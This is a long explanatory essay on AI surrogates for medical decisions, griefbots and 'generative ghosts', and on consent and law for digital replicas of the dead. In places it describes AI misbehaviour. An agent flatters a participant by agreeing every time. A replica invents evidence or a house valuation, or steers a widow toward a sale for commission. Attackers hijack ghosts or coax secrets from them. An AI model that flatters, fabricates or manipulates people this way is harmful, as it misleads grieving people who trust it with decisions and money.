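Supporters of the P4 often cite a study in which researchers from Stanford and Google DeepMind built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews and had the simulations answer a survey of social attitudes. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy of this sort would be much better than most relatives manage. But if someone repeated 80% of their answers, the simulation would match only 68% of that person's answers, which is about what relatives achieve on medical questions.

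Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, gives another reason to doubt the comparison. The Stanford team put each interview transcript into the model's prompt. She expects a fine-tuned P4 to do worse because it wouldn't have the person's original words in its prompt.

### Fifteen people train an agent

Sim and colleagues' experiment is the most revealing so far because it shows how people react to an agent's decisions about them. The 15 volunteers, whose average age was 53, had responded to social media posters aimed at people with personal or family experience of life-limiting illness. Six couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them.

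After a short video and an information sheet about CPR, each participant told the agent which daily activities mattered to them and chose goals such as avoiding suffering or prolonging life. They also rated from 1 to 10 how much pain, and how much expense, they would accept to live longer. They then worked through five scenarios. Three were the infection, incurable cancer and last weeks of life already described. In the other two, they were bedbound after chemotherapy or in a nursing home with mounting costs.

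In each round, participants recorded their own decision and reasons before they saw the agent's recommendation. The agent was GPT-4o, prompted with the participant's stated values and latest feedback. It was not fine-tuned and did not use an archive of messages. It showed its reasoning and recommended for or against CPR. Participants then said whether they agreed and could adjust their settings for the next round.

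Sim and colleagues report that participants agreed with the agent in 65 of their 75 decisions, or 86.7%. This figure doesn't measure how often the agent had predicted what they wanted.

| What happened | Decisions | Share of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recommended what the person had already chosen | 56 | 74.7% |
| It recommended the opposite, and the person then accepted its view | 9 | 12.0% |
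| It recommended the opposite, and the person rejected its view | 10 | 13.3% |

The first row is the fairer measure of prediction, and at 74.7% the agent still looks more accurate than most relatives. But much of that accuracy came from scenarios that made people's choices easy to predict. The first two described patients who were relatively well, and the last three described advanced decline. A rule that gave everyone CPR in the first two scenarios and nobody CPR in the last three would have matched 53 of the 75 individual choices that Sim and colleagues published. The agent, which had information about each person's values, matched three more.

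This comparison is a little unfair, since the rule benefits from hindsight. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and a newer one might do better. But the study included too few people to show that the agent reflected much about them as individuals.

### Who was training whom

The most interesting result is that people changed their minds almost half the time, in nine cases, when the agent contradicted them about their own wishes. One man, who said he had never heard of advance care planning, accepted the agent's answer three rounds in a row after choosing the opposite himself. The agent recommended CPR he had refused in two of those rounds and recommended against CPR he had wanted in the other.

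That could be good, because a first reaction to a frightening scenario isn't necessarily a person's considered view, and the agent may have pointed out a conflict with values they had stated a few minutes earlier. One woman said she didn't know how to speak for herself, but that the bot gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". Another felt that "the bot was training me to do the ACP [advance care planning] properly".

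It could also be deference to a fluent explanation. The study can't separate the two, because nobody asked participants the same questions again a week later without the agent. Sometimes the agent went along with the participant instead. One man wanted CPR in all five scenarios, even with weeks to live, and the agent agreed every time. He complained that it was "very agreeable" and wished it had challenged him.

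Anyone who judges such an agent by whether people agree with it will therefore mistake persuasion for accuracy. At the bedside, the agent will be persuading someone other than the patient. If people defer to it about their own wishes, a tired son guessing at his mother's wishes will probably defer more readily.

### Four jobs for the agent

In group discussions afterwards, participants imagined four roles for the agent. Sim and colleagues sorted these roles by how much the agent would do alone and how much control people would keep.

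As an elicitor, the agent would ask questions to help people work out what they wanted, and leave the decision to them. Participants found a bare yes or no too crude. One wanted the agent to describe the suffering in each scenario, because otherwise she would assume that CPR would return her to normal. Others asked for information no agent could reliably know, such as how much pain they would feel and how long their family's savings would last.

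As an educational tool, an AI agent would let people rehearse difficult situations and help families talk about them. One woman, whose mother often relied on her to interpret at medical appointments, wanted her mother's wishes to come "from my mom's own mind" so that she wouldn't later feel guilty about making the wrong decision.

As a legal proxy, an AI agent would defend a patient's wishes against relatives or doctors. One participant said his mother had asked for a quiet death, but he panicked in her last hours and told the doctor the opposite. Another said she would trust the bot over relatives "that want you to live no matter what".

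An AI agent acting as a proxy with human sign-off would argue for the patient, while a person took responsibility for the decision. One woman trusted the agent because she had trained it, but still wanted a human witness: "It's just so cold when it's just me and the bot." Another participant thought decisions about life support were too painful for any bot to make.

Sim and colleagues favour an advocate, a role between these, which could repeat and explain a patient's wishes without having the final say. They think this could be feasible within five to ten years. The legal proxy would need new laws. Both roles with strong human control depend on trusted people, and the shortage of such people is what made an agent appealing in the first place.

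### Predicting a choice without her reasons

An agent might correctly predict that the mother would refuse CPR without identifying her reasons. Starke and Jox argued in response to the P4 that respecting a patient requires understanding her reasons, which takes knowing her for a long time. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know that Grandpa doesn't want treatment in a long coma, even if nobody can say why. Relatives often don't know the reasons either, and many people can't explain their own preferences.

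The reply works when the patient has already considered the situation. The patient's reasons matter more when something changes. One of Sim and colleagues' participants, a widow with young children, chose CPR in most scenarios, although she knew it rarely works, because she wanted her children to know that everyone had tried. An agent that had recorded only her choices would keep recommending CPR even when her children's feelings were no longer relevant, while someone who knew her reason might not.

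Earp and colleagues also point out that a P4 could give reasons for its predictions, which people could then check. In their example, a prediction cites a 1990 email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. Such a citation would be very useful, but a model fine-tuned on his emails can produce a convincing one without having retrieved anything, so someone would have to find the original email.

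Marchegiani bases her whole objection on this. If the archive holds something like the mother's message about her brother's ventilator, the family should read it directly, with its date and context, which fine-tuning discards. If the mother never wrote anything relevant, the P4 fills the gap from general patterns in its training, so it is effectively a PPP even though it looks personal.

Mixed evidence is an even bigger problem. Marchegiani imagines Alice, who for most of her life repeated her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin. She recently told a close friend that she has doubts, but she still expresses the old view to her family. A fine-tuned model will tend to reproduce whatever she said most often.

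Her alternative is a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search the archive and show the patient's own statements, for and against, with dates and links. This seems better than a P4 for most families, but it isn't neutral. Her sample output lists Alice's organ donor registration as a sign that she might not want life support, though many donors would want every available treatment. Her proposal also exposes more of the patient's private life, as she accepts, because a search for views on ventilators may reveal an affair. And she considers only archives with relevant evidence or none, which leaves out cases where hundreds of small remarks suggest the same preference but none is worth quoting alone. A model might detect that pattern, but the family would have no good way to check it.

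Funer and Hempeler think that even a correct prediction would only be evidence of what a patient would have decided, whereas an advance directive is a decision she has made, just as signing a contract is a decision. They would rather use AI to help more people write directives. Earp and colleagues answer that health services have promoted advance care planning for decades with limited uptake, and they cite a review that found no evidence that such planning made care fit patients' goals better.

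A suggestion from the commentators Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style could satisfy both sides. The P4 would draft an advance directive while the person was still well, and she would correct and approve it. Her approval would turn the prediction into her own decision, and her corrections would show how accurate it was. Given Sim and colleagues' results, she should write down her own answers first.

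### Changing minds and missing answers

An archive can only describe a person as they were when they wrote it. In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad calls the mistake of treating old values as current ones the "frozen self". He proposes dating every stated preference and letting people revise or withdraw it as their illness progresses. People need this option, since nine of Sim and colleagues' 15 participants changed at least one setting within a single session. One woman cut both her pain and cost ratings from 5 to 1 after the nursing-home scenario.

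Regular updates can't capture preferences that change after the patient loses capacity. In Harvard Gazette's *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* (2025), the bioethicist Rebecca Brendel observes that people's preferences change after devastating injuries. Someone who was sure that she couldn't bear paralysis may find that she can. Records from before the injury can't show this, and neither can an advance directive or a relative's memory. Earp and colleagues are right that the P4 is no worse than the alternatives here, but a prediction stated as a high percentage could make the problem easier to forget.

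This also makes the agent hard to test. Nobody can ask a patient who died after doctors withheld treatment whether they were right, and a patient who recovers after treatment may judge the decision differently now that she has survived. Feedback from survivors alone would come mostly from people who had been treated.

Earp and colleagues propose testing the P4 on hypothetical cases, as researchers do with relatives, and, where possible, following people who are close to losing capacity. That is probably the best available method, but it doesn't fit well with another view they hold. Following the philosopher Ben Schwan, they say the P4 should predict what best fits a patient's deeper values, which may not be what she would choose. If a morbid fear of needles would make her refuse a drug she needed, the P4 should still recommend the drug, but a test based on people's stated choices would count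 that as an error.

How accurate an agent needs to be depends on what it would replace. In 2024, Earp and colleagues thought that it need only be somewhat more accurate than relatives. Critics replied that an agent used to challenge relatives should clearly outperform them, and that the cost of building it and protecting its data also matters. For a patient with no relatives, an agent only as accurate as a typical relative would be a large improvement, but nobody at her bedside would know her well enough to notice its mistakes.

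### Errors that fall unequally and can't be undone

A model can be equally accurate for two groups of patients, yet its errors can harm one group more than the other. Suppose it is right about 70 of every 100 people in each group, but 10 of the 30 errors in the first group and 20 of the 30 in the second are do-not-resuscitate recommendations for people who wanted CPR. Twice as many people in the second group could then die without treatment they would have chosen.

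Ahmad explains why the usual remedies don't settle this. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and partly because history has given them reason to mistrust hospitals. A model trained on patients' records would learn this difference. Forcing it to recommend such orders at equal rates could push Black patients towards a choice that fewer of them want, but leaving the difference alone could preserve the effects of poor communication. We can't tell which is happening from the rates alone, so someone has to find out why patients chose as they did.

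He also argues for training the model to treat withholding CPR from a patient who wanted it as a worse error than giving it to one who didn't. A patient who doesn't get the CPR she wanted dies, but after unwanted CPR, her family and doctors can still review her treatment.

Suppose the designers decide that withholding CPR from a patient who would want it is nine times as bad as giving it to one who would refuse. The model should recommend against CPR only when it estimates a more than 90% chance that the patient would refuse. At exactly 90%, a 10% chance of the worse error balances a 90% chance of the lesser one. Choosing the number nine is a moral judgement. A higher number means more people go through resuscitation they had hoped to avoid, and some of them would disagree with the designers' choice.

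In Sim and colleagues' study, 19 recommendations contradicted the participant's own choice. Thirteen were for CPR that the person had refused, and six were against CPR that the person had wanted, though those six people could object because they were in a workshop.

Supporters and critics largely agree that the main safeguard is for the agent to advise and people to decide. Ahmad adds that families should be able to see the evidence, challenge a recommendation and have an ethics committee review it. Earp and colleagues would let families ignore the P4 altogether, unless the patient had wanted it used. Critics worry that a relative who disagreed with it would feel obliged to prove it wrong. Supporters reply that families already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, and that disagreeing with the P4 might show a son that he was expressing his own wishes rather than his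 mother's. Both could happen in the same case, but an agent that gave its evidence before its conclusion would at least let him form his own view first.

### Appointing a chatbot

A patient might prefer to give the software real authority. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, uses the word "roboagents" for chatbots that patients appoint in an advance directive to make medical decisions for them. A roboagent could be a personal AI companion that already has information about the patient, or a chatbot with no training on her values.

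Appointing a roboagent answers part of Funer and Hempeler's objection, because the patient has deliberately chosen who should decide. People who appoint a friend do the same, accepting that the friend may sometimes get it wrong. For someone with no friend to appoint, or whose family would ignore her wishes, a roboagent could be a reasonable choice. If she appointed an untrained chatbot, though, she would be relying on its general judgement, so it wouldn't be a decision agent in the sense used here.

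A friend also stays roughly the same person, whereas a company might update the model several times, or withdraw it, between the day she signs the directive and the day she needs it. She would have tested only the first version. The essay raises further concerns about bias, consent, the family's trust and the well-being of doctors who would have to carry out a chatbot's decisions. It calls for the law to clarify the status of such an appointment.

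No hospital appears to use an AI surrogate of any kind. Experts told Belanger (2025), in *Should an AI copy of you help decide*, that none had done so by October 2025, though Ahmad hopes to change that. The National Academies' *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* (2026), a pair of webinars, covered tools that identify people who might benefit from palliative care, talk to patients, or help doctors during appointments. The announcement doesn't mention predicting what an unconscious patient would want. A hospital could be testing an AI surrogate privately, but none seems to have said so.

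## The case for one agent that both comforts and acts

Suppose the mother had spent a year training an agent to state her wishes in hospital. She might well want it to keep talking to her son after her death and help him find the deeds to her house. In *Generative Ghosts*, Morris and Brubaker (2024) think people may routinely create agents like this within our lifetimes. Morris, of Google DeepMind, studies how people interact with AI. Brubaker, of the University of Colorado Boulder, was lead researcher on the Facebook team that built memorial profiles.

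### From clone to ghost

A generative ghost might carry out complex tasks, including paid work, with little supervision. Morris and Brubaker expect many to begin as "generative clones", agents that stand in for living people. Their example is a busy professional whose clone answers her less important emails so convincingly that the recipients think she wrote them. When she dies, the clone becomes a ghost. The software doesn't have to change, so she needs to decide beforehand which tasks it should stop doing.

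They describe possible ghosts along seven dimensions.

| Dimension | The choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The person creates the ghost, or somebody else does, with or without permission | A woman plans her own ghost, or a fan builds one of a dead comedian |
| Deployment timeline | It starts work before the death or after it | An email clone carries on, or a family starts from scratch |
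| Anthropomorphism paradigm | It speaks as the dead person or about them | First-person or third-person mode |
| Multiplicity | One ghost or several | Separate ghosts for family and colleagues |
| Cutoff date | It stays as the person was, or goes on changing | A dead child's ghost stays six, or grows up |
| Embodiment | It has a body or it doesn't | A robot or a mixed-reality avatar, or only a chat window |
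| Representee type | It represents a human or an animal | A grandfather, or the family dog |

A ghost whose knowledge stops at the person's death may represent them more faithfully, but it can't give useful advice about house prices ten years later. A ghost that keeps up with the news can, though each update takes it further from anything the person thought or said. Having several ghosts protects privacy, because the one for colleagues needn't hold messages meant for a husband. A single agent for everybody would hold those messages and have to avoid revealing them to colleagues.

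### What exists in December 2026

Morris and Brubaker foresee ghosts that offer advice at a great-grandchild's wedding, tell relatives where the passwords are, or teach a surviving spouse to mend the kitchen tap. A novelist's ghost might go on writing in her style and support her family, partly replacing life insurance. A ghost might also settle disputes over what a will means. Morris and Brubaker ask, too, whether relatives and doctors could consult such an agent about its owner's medical care if she were incapacitated. Because she would still be alive, the agent would be a clone rather than a ghost, and it would be doing the work of a decision agent.

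Startups already offer AIs that talk like dead relatives, as CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (2026) reports. A digital twin from Eternos costs about $5,000, according to the business magazine Worth. Some products already serve both family and work. Ask Me Anything's *A personal AI built from your own words* advertises an AI that can keep a grandparent's stories "askable" or share a professional's expertise, and that labels every reply as known, inferred or unknown. The company counted 66 AIs on its site in November 2026. These AIs answer questions but don't run anyone's affairs.

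AI replicas of living people already earn money. The performer Lily Phillips launched a $9.99 AI twin that sells fans explicit chats, photos and videos, according to IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Lily Phillips Launches $9.99 AI Sex Twin* (2026). A replica of a dead person that supports her family by working is still a forecast. At a 2026 SXSW festival panel, which Worth covered, Morris imagined one working as a computer science professor in the cloud.

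Help with an estate is also a forecast. CU Boulder's *The Age of AI Ghosts* (2025) listed it among the things future ghosts could do, while Brubaker and his students were testing how people felt about early versions. Living people made the decisions in the two nearest working examples. Brian Dema's RichieBot gives him business advice based on his father's papers. The avatar of Chris Pelkey expressed forgiveness for his killer in court, and the judge praised the video and imposed 10.5 years, a year more than the state had asked for.

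The most detailed plan for an agent that acts after a person's death is a design exercise, *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026). It proposes an "agentic will", which a person signs while alive. Once witnesses or official records confirm the death, an agent starts up with the money and memories the person assigned to it. The agent runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, and buys its own computing power. Visitors to the project's website can draft a will and rehearse it in a simulation, but Hu and Long don't activate the wills and have built no agent of a dead person. The financial side is more realistic, because experimental AI agents already hold digital wallets and pay their own running costs.

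### Reasons to combine them

A griefbot and a decision agent would both start from the mother's 40,000 messages. If two companies each hold a copy, the messages can leak from two places, and a correction she makes in one product won't reach the other. A clone that has worked for her for years also has an advantage over a replica that relatives build after the funeral, because she has corrected its draft emails when they didn't sound like her or made promises she wouldn't have made. Those corrections would be a better guide to how she dealt with her accountant than to what she would say to a grieving son, but most griefbots have less to work from.

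She could also settle everything in one act of consent. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, who helped design the P4, said in ScienceNews.dk's *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan* that nobody should make a personalised model of someone without that person's consent, though the law didn't then require it. Such consent might be as detailed as the questions Hu and Long's automated interviewer asks, which cover what the agent may say and to whom, whether it may speak as the dead person, what it may spend, and what should end it. Participants can return weeks later and change their answers.

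Asking people about speech and action together exposes contradictions in what they want. Hu and Long describe people who want their agent to be silent but also to console their mother, or who deny it money but give it duties that cost money. Two separate products might never reveal these conflicts. But a single signature could hide how different the permissions are. Someone may be happy for a replica to tell her jokes but appalled if it handled her savings, so a sound consent form would have to let her accept one and refuse the other.

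A single agent offers the family continuity. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* describes a hypothetical teenage girl who loses her father and slowly forgets how his guidance felt. A replica with his jokes and his way of giving advice could remind her of the values he taught her, and so of how he shaped her. On this view, advice is part of the relationship, and a replica that could only console her would leave out much of what a father does.

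The best argument for combining the two is that a replica could talk through the dead person's reasons. A decision agent might estimate an 80% chance that a dead husband would have wanted his wife to sell their house. A replica could add that he was worried about the stairs. If she installs a stairlift, she would know that this reason no longer applies. She could also ask the replica what he would have thought of renting out the top floor. But she would still need to see which messages the reasons came from, and a decision agent could show her those without imitating him.

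### Carrying on a person's projects

A combined agent might benefit the person who dies as well as the family. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (Iglesias, Earp and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who want longer lives often want particular things from the extra years, and that a replica could provide some of them. The paper builds on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which comes in degrees.

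Iglesias and colleagues ask readers to imagine that a nuclear missile is a few seconds away. The machine that would have made a conscious copy of you is broken, but you can press a button to have another machine train a language model on everything you have ever written or said. They aren't sure whether you would have any reason, for your own sake, to press it, and they expect readers to disagree. They suggest that you have more reason to care about a future being with your working brain, or about a conscious copy, than about a doppelgänger that only talks like you.

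Their case for doppelgängers doesn't depend on the answer. You can satisfy some desires only by experiencing something, such as seeing Halley's Comet in old age. Others depend on what happens in the world, whether or not you are there. An architect wants her cathedral finished, and a father wants his child's life to go well. A doppelgänger could help with these even if it feels nothing. A novelist with Alzheimer's disease might therefore reasonably spend her last lucid months training one to complete her book, instead of rushing to finish it herself.

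A doppelgänger may satisfy her if she wanted readers to have the story, but it can't if she wanted to have written the book herself. *The Authenticity Requirement* (2025), a reply to the paper, argues that pursuing such goods through digital twins can be self-defeating.

Iglesias and colleagues point to people who go on loving a partner in a coma, and argue that such a relationship isn't worthless just because one partner may experience nothing. But the partner in the coma is still the person they love, while a doppelgänger is a model of that person, and this difference may be why sitting at the bedside matters to them. Iglesias and colleagues claim only that a doppelgänger could be a "second-best" option, and they leave most of the ethical and legal questions for later work.

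Projects require action and relationships require conversation, so a doppelgänger that did everything the paper describes would be a combined agent. Other researchers, including some sympathetic to doppelgängers, doubt that one model should do both. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity*, which Earp co-wrote, separates task-specific doppelgängers, such as the P4, from relational ones, which imitate a person within a particular relationship. A "super-model" that merged all of a woman's relationships might answer her grandchildren as she once spoke to her lovers. D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski, in *I Contain Multitudes*, also call for several designs. Iglesias and colleagues' imaginary machine avoids the problem by releasing intimate messages only to a partner whose identity it has checked, but they assume this ability without explaining how to build it.

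### The dangers that supporters list

Morris and Brubaker give the risks as much attention as the benefits. A thief might coax passwords or family secrets out of a ghost with innocent-looking questions. A hijacker could lock the family out and demand a ransom, or quietly alter how the ghost behaves. In a puppetry attack, a mourner believes she is talking to the ghost, but the replies come from a criminal or a bot the criminal has substituted. The SXSW panel discussed attackers who use a mourner's trust to push her into bad financial decisions. These are predictions, and neither Morris and Brubaker nor Worth describes a real hijacking of a griefbot.

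A company could exploit the same trust without any hacking. Morris imagined a platform that learns how attached a user is to her grandfather's avatar and then demands "five thousand dollars a month, or else we're gonna delete Grandpa." *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* describes a hypothetical replica of a dead mother that persuades her daughter, who has weight problems, to buy a slimming tea. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who was on the panel, observed that talking to a ghost feels like a conversation between two parties but always involves a third, the company behind it.

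The dead person may also be the source of the harm. An abusive husband could design a ghost to keep tormenting his family, which is one reason Morris and Brubaker suggest an emergency override. Hu and Long's agent would have no such override, and people could stop it only through a procedure the dead person had approved in advance. They recognise that this has a drawback. Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and we have *The Trial* because Brod refused, whereas a faithful agent would have burned them.

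Drift can happen without anyone intending it. Hu and Long would fix the signed will at death but let the agent move to newer language models. An instruction such as "look after my wife" might then lead to different actions under each model. Hu and Long list this as an unsolved problem.

If ghosts became common, they would affect more than individual families. Morris and Brubaker worry that ghosts doing jobs could lower wages for the living or tie a field to old ideas. Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges*, add that widespread use would change how people understand loss. People might then judge griefbots by standards that differ from ours and that we can't know in advance.

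### The widow and the house

Suppose a retired electrician managed his household's money for forty years. In his last two years, an AI clone of him answered his email and paid the bills, and he agreed that it could keep talking to his wife after he died. Eight months after the funeral, she talks to it most evenings, and it answers in his voice. A buyer offers $380,000 in cash for the house if she accepts by Friday. She asks the clone what to do, and it says, "Take it, love. I never wanted you stuck here on your own."

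This could be good advice. The replica might have found an email from 2022 in which her husband told his brother that the stairs would be too much for her one day. It can also find the invoice for the new roof, which she didn't know he had kept. But she trusts the replica because it has comforted her for eight months, which isn't evidence that it is right about houses. The line about being stuck on her own may come from the email, or it may be what a language model would write for almost any husband.

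An invented detail does more harm if she acts on it. If the replica makes up a story about the day they chose the wallpaper, she has a false memory, which is a real but limited harm. If it makes up a valuation of $380,000 when similar houses are selling for $430,000, and she sells at that price, she loses $50,000.

A hijacker also gains more from a replica that can act. If the replica can only talk, the hijacker still has to persuade the widow to ring the lawyer or go to the bank, where somebody may ask questions. The husband's legal permission for the clone to act on his behalf generally ends when he dies, but his passwords may still work. If the replica can still send email from the couple's account, a hijacker could give the lawyer a new account number for the proceeds while she is asleep.

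The company also has more to gain from steering her. If an estate agent paid it 1% of the price for an introduction, it would earn $3,800, far more than anyone makes on a box of slimming tea. The replica could steer her without lying, just by mentioning the stairs more often.

Drift becomes harder to spot. After an update, she would soon notice if the replica stopped calling her "love", but she might not notice that the replica of a man who always waited for three quotes now favoured quick decisions. Before each update, somebody could ask the new version the same twenty questions about money and compare its replies with answers he approved while alive. That test could miss changes in how the replica handles situations he probably wouldn't have thought to include, such as a cash offer that expires on Friday.

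The widow's daughter thinks her mother should wait to sell the house. Morris and Brubaker foresee families having to weigh a ghost's recommendations against those of living relatives, and here the daughter would be arguing with a simulation of her father. The widow can close the app if she regrets a conversation, but she can't get the house back once the sale has gone through.

Supporters could keep the single agent and restrict what it does. It might find papers and draft letters but never send, sign or pay. Morris and Brubaker suggest that ghosts should perhaps speak only when the living start the conversation, and that a short-lived ghost might be enough for managing an estate. For a decision as large as selling the house, the agent could stop using the husband's voice, show her his emails with their dates, and tell her to see an independent adviser before she replies to the buyer. These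 limits would stop a hijacked replica from redirecting the money by itself. They would protect her less from what the replica has already told her in his voice, which could still lead her to sign the contract.

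## Who can authorise a replica to speak or act

The retired electrician agreed that his clone could keep talking to his wife after he died. He never said whether it could advise her to sell the house, and he may never have considered it. Supporters of a combined agent hope a single consent can cover both. Critics think that comforting a widow and helping her sell her house need separate permission, possibly from different people.

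### Four permissions

A replica may need permission to keep a person's data, to imitate her, to state what she would want, or to act in her name. People often confuse these permissions because the same messages can be used for all four purposes.

The mother who let her son record six hours of tape allowed him to keep it and play it back, but she didn't necessarily agree to an imitation. A voice clone made from the tape could say things she never chose to say, such as an apology for the divorce, and she can't correct it.

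Permission to imitate a dead person covers a performance. A claim about what that person would want is more serious, because other people may rely on it. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* (Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe, 2026) mentions The Shotline, a campaign in which parents of shooting victims used AI versions of the victims' voices to lobby Congress for gun reform. If anyone can authorise the use of a dead child's voice, the parents probably can. But their permission can't show that the child would have supported a particular bill, even though the voice makes it sound as if the child did. Courts may also reject a replica that the family approved, as an Arizona appeals court did in September 2026 when it overturned the sentence of Chris Pelkey's killer.

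Knowing what a person would want doesn't give anyone the authority to do it. A son might be certain that his mother wanted a neighbour to have her car, yet have no right to sign it over. Buyers and banks need to know whose signature is valid and who is liable for a mistake, and they can't learn either from a prediction of her wishes, even an accurate one.

People can also grant a later permission without the earlier ones. The volunteers in the resuscitation study told an agent their values but did not give it an archive or a voice. A woman might want her hospital to consult such an agent and still be horrified by a chatbot that imitated her in conversations with her son.

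Permission to use a replica also applies to a particular audience. Kozlovski and colleagues imagine Anne Clark, who spends her last years recording journals and interviews so that her family can talk to a digital version of her. The software also works with social media, so relatives could add "Anne" to a group chat. She made the replica for her family, and nobody can now ask her whether it may talk to their friends as well.

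### Two men, one of whom was asked

Michael Bommer consented to his replica about as fully as anyone has. After his terminal diagnosis, he worked with Eternos himself and supplied autobiographical answers and the 300 phrases for his voice. Shi and DiFranzo cite a German newspaper report that the replica would belong to his wife, who could decide whether to delete it.

Even so, his consent didn't cover everything. His wife wasn't sure she would use the replica, and he couldn't decide that for her. The replica also ran partly on language models from outside companies, so a later version might answer differently from the one he had tried.

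In March 2024, a synthetic video of Qiao Renliang, a Chinese singer and actor who died in 2016, circulated on short-video platforms. It showed him greeting his fans. Nobody had asked Qiao for permission, and his father told a news outlet that no one had consulted the family and that he wanted the video removed. A separate newspaper investigation found people selling such recreations of celebrities and courses in how to make them. According to later reports, the content was taken down, but Shi and DiFranzo couldn't verify that the platforms had removed every copy or prevented reposting.

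Public footage was enough to make the video without a private archive. With an "AI-generated" label, fans would have known it was fake, but the father would still have had no say. His objection is good evidence of what the video did to the family, though it doesn't prove what his son would have wanted.

Joshua Barbeau's simulation of his fiancée falls between these cases. He had her messages and knew her intimately, but Shi and DiFranzo found no public record that she had authorised it.

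### What companies tell outsiders

In their August 2026 audit of 93 systems, Shi and DiFranzo also looked at what outsiders can learn about permission from terms, privacy policies, help pages and app-store listings. They usually found very little. One primary coder marked the information on each topic as "thin" if it was absent, ambiguous or generic.

| Thin public information on | All 93 systems | 53 for dead humans | 17 for pets | 23 general persona and voice tools |
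|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave permission | 82 | 51 | 17 | 14 |
| How to object | 82 | 49 | 15 | 18 |
| How to delete or export material | 77 | 45 | 12 | 20 |

Fifty-three systems relied on the uploader's word that they were entitled to represent the person, and 12 left the matter unclear, for a total of 65. The consent figure is higher, at 82, because Shi and DiFranzo also looked for an explanation of what happens when relatives or carers disagree. Part of the figure therefore reflects how few companies publish a plan for such disputes. All 24 static memorial sites count as thin under this rule, although they don't attribute new words to anyone.

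For people who wanted to object to a replica, 52 systems offered a general report form, 12 gave only an email address and 18 showed no route. Eleven described a clearer process for reporting impersonation or requesting a takedown. A woman who found a replica of her mother on one of the 52 could complain, but might not know what evidence to send, who would decide, or whether the replica would stay active in the meantime. Only 15 systems offered a clear way to export material.

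The audit can't show how companies behave, because Shi and DiFranzo didn't open accounts, upload anything or send test complaints. A company that publishes little about disputes might still handle them well by email, and one with an impressive policy might ignore it. Shi and DiFranzo reply that relatives who never sign up have only the public pages to go on. That reply is convincing for objections but less so for deletion, which mostly concerns customers who can see the controls in their own accounts.

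There was no second coder, so it's also unclear whether another reader would have drawn the line between "generic" and "clear" in the same place. The coder had low confidence in the coding of 20 systems. Without them, consent information was thin in 64 of the remaining 73 systems, objection information in 62, and deletion or export information in 58. Those shares are all within four percentage points of the originals, so the findings don't depend on the doubtful cases. However, the searches were mainly in English, so they provide little evidence about the Chinese market, where the Qiao videos appeared.

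### Relational authority

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that consent given when a replica is created isn't enough. They propose "relational authority", in which authority over a replica is spread among people, records, companies and audiences, and must remain traceable as these change. Replacing the language model, passing the replica to a relative, or moving it from a private app to a public feed reopens the question of authority.

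Under this proposal, each replica would have a record of who made it and on what basis. The sister could then see whether it was "created from interviews recorded by the represented person" or "created by a family member from uploaded messages". People could object if the replica used their photographs or messages, if they had a role in the family or estate, or if it had appeared in their feed. The company would have to preserve the disputed material, say whose permission it was relying on, and explain its decision. It could remove one photograph or pause the voice without deleting everything.

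The pet services show why this might help. Suppose two people looked after a dog, and one creates a memorial that talks in the dog's voice. The other likes the photographs but hates the voice. None of the 17 services described a way to handle such a disagreement. The dog can't have consented, so the dispute is plainly between two people with a shared history. Many arguments over human replicas may also be largely between people with a shared history.

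Relational authority is more useful for identifying who should be heard than for deciding whose wishes should prevail. If a son wants to keep the voice and his sister wants it silenced, the company would decide, and it has a financial interest in siding with the son because he pays the subscription. A court would not have that conflict of interest, but it would need some law to apply.

### Powers that end at death

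While the mother was unconscious, a durable power of attorney could have let her son manage her money, and a separate one for healthcare could have let him make medical decisions with her doctor. These powers generally end when she dies. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which many US states have adopted for financial powers, ends them automatically at death but protects someone who continues to act in good faith without knowing of the death.

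The same Act defines an agent as a person, which includes companies but not software. A decision agent that pays her bills is therefore a tool of whoever holds the power, and that person remains responsible for it.

After her death, an executor collects her property, pays her debts and distributes the rest. The executor's authority comes from the will, usually with a court's confirmation, so the son may have to stop acting in his earlier role before he can start as executor. He might then be able to sell her house, but only on behalf of the estate. If a replica emailed the buyer as his mother, it would misstate who was selling.

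An executor doesn't automatically get her messages either. Most US states have a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, which generally lets executors see a list of a dead person's communications but requires her consent before a provider releases their contents. She could have given it in her will or through the provider's settings. That consent lets the executor read her messages but doesn't settle whether anyone may imitate her. O'Grady (2026) reports in *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* that Leah Plunkett of Harvard Law School considers it unsettled what survivors may do with recordings, even those they own.

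Someone who wants software to influence her affairs after death could put assets in a trust and instruct the trustee to consult the software. A trustee's authority can continue after the person who set up the trust dies, and a human or a company would still answer for each decision. No human or company would answer for the decisions of the blockchain agent in Hu and Long's "agentic will".

### Who owns a dead person's likeness

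California's likeness law protects a "deceased personality", meaning someone whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death. That covers film stars, and perhaps a crime victim whose death became famous, but not the mother in the example.

*California AB 1836* (2024) requires consent to use a digital replica of anyone it covers in an audiovisual work or sound recording. Damages are the greater of $10,000 or the actual loss, and the right lasts for 70 years. The law exempts news, satire, scholarship and most biographical uses. A digital replica must reproduce a recognisable voice or appearance, so a text-only griefbot falls outside the definition, however well it copies someone's phrases.

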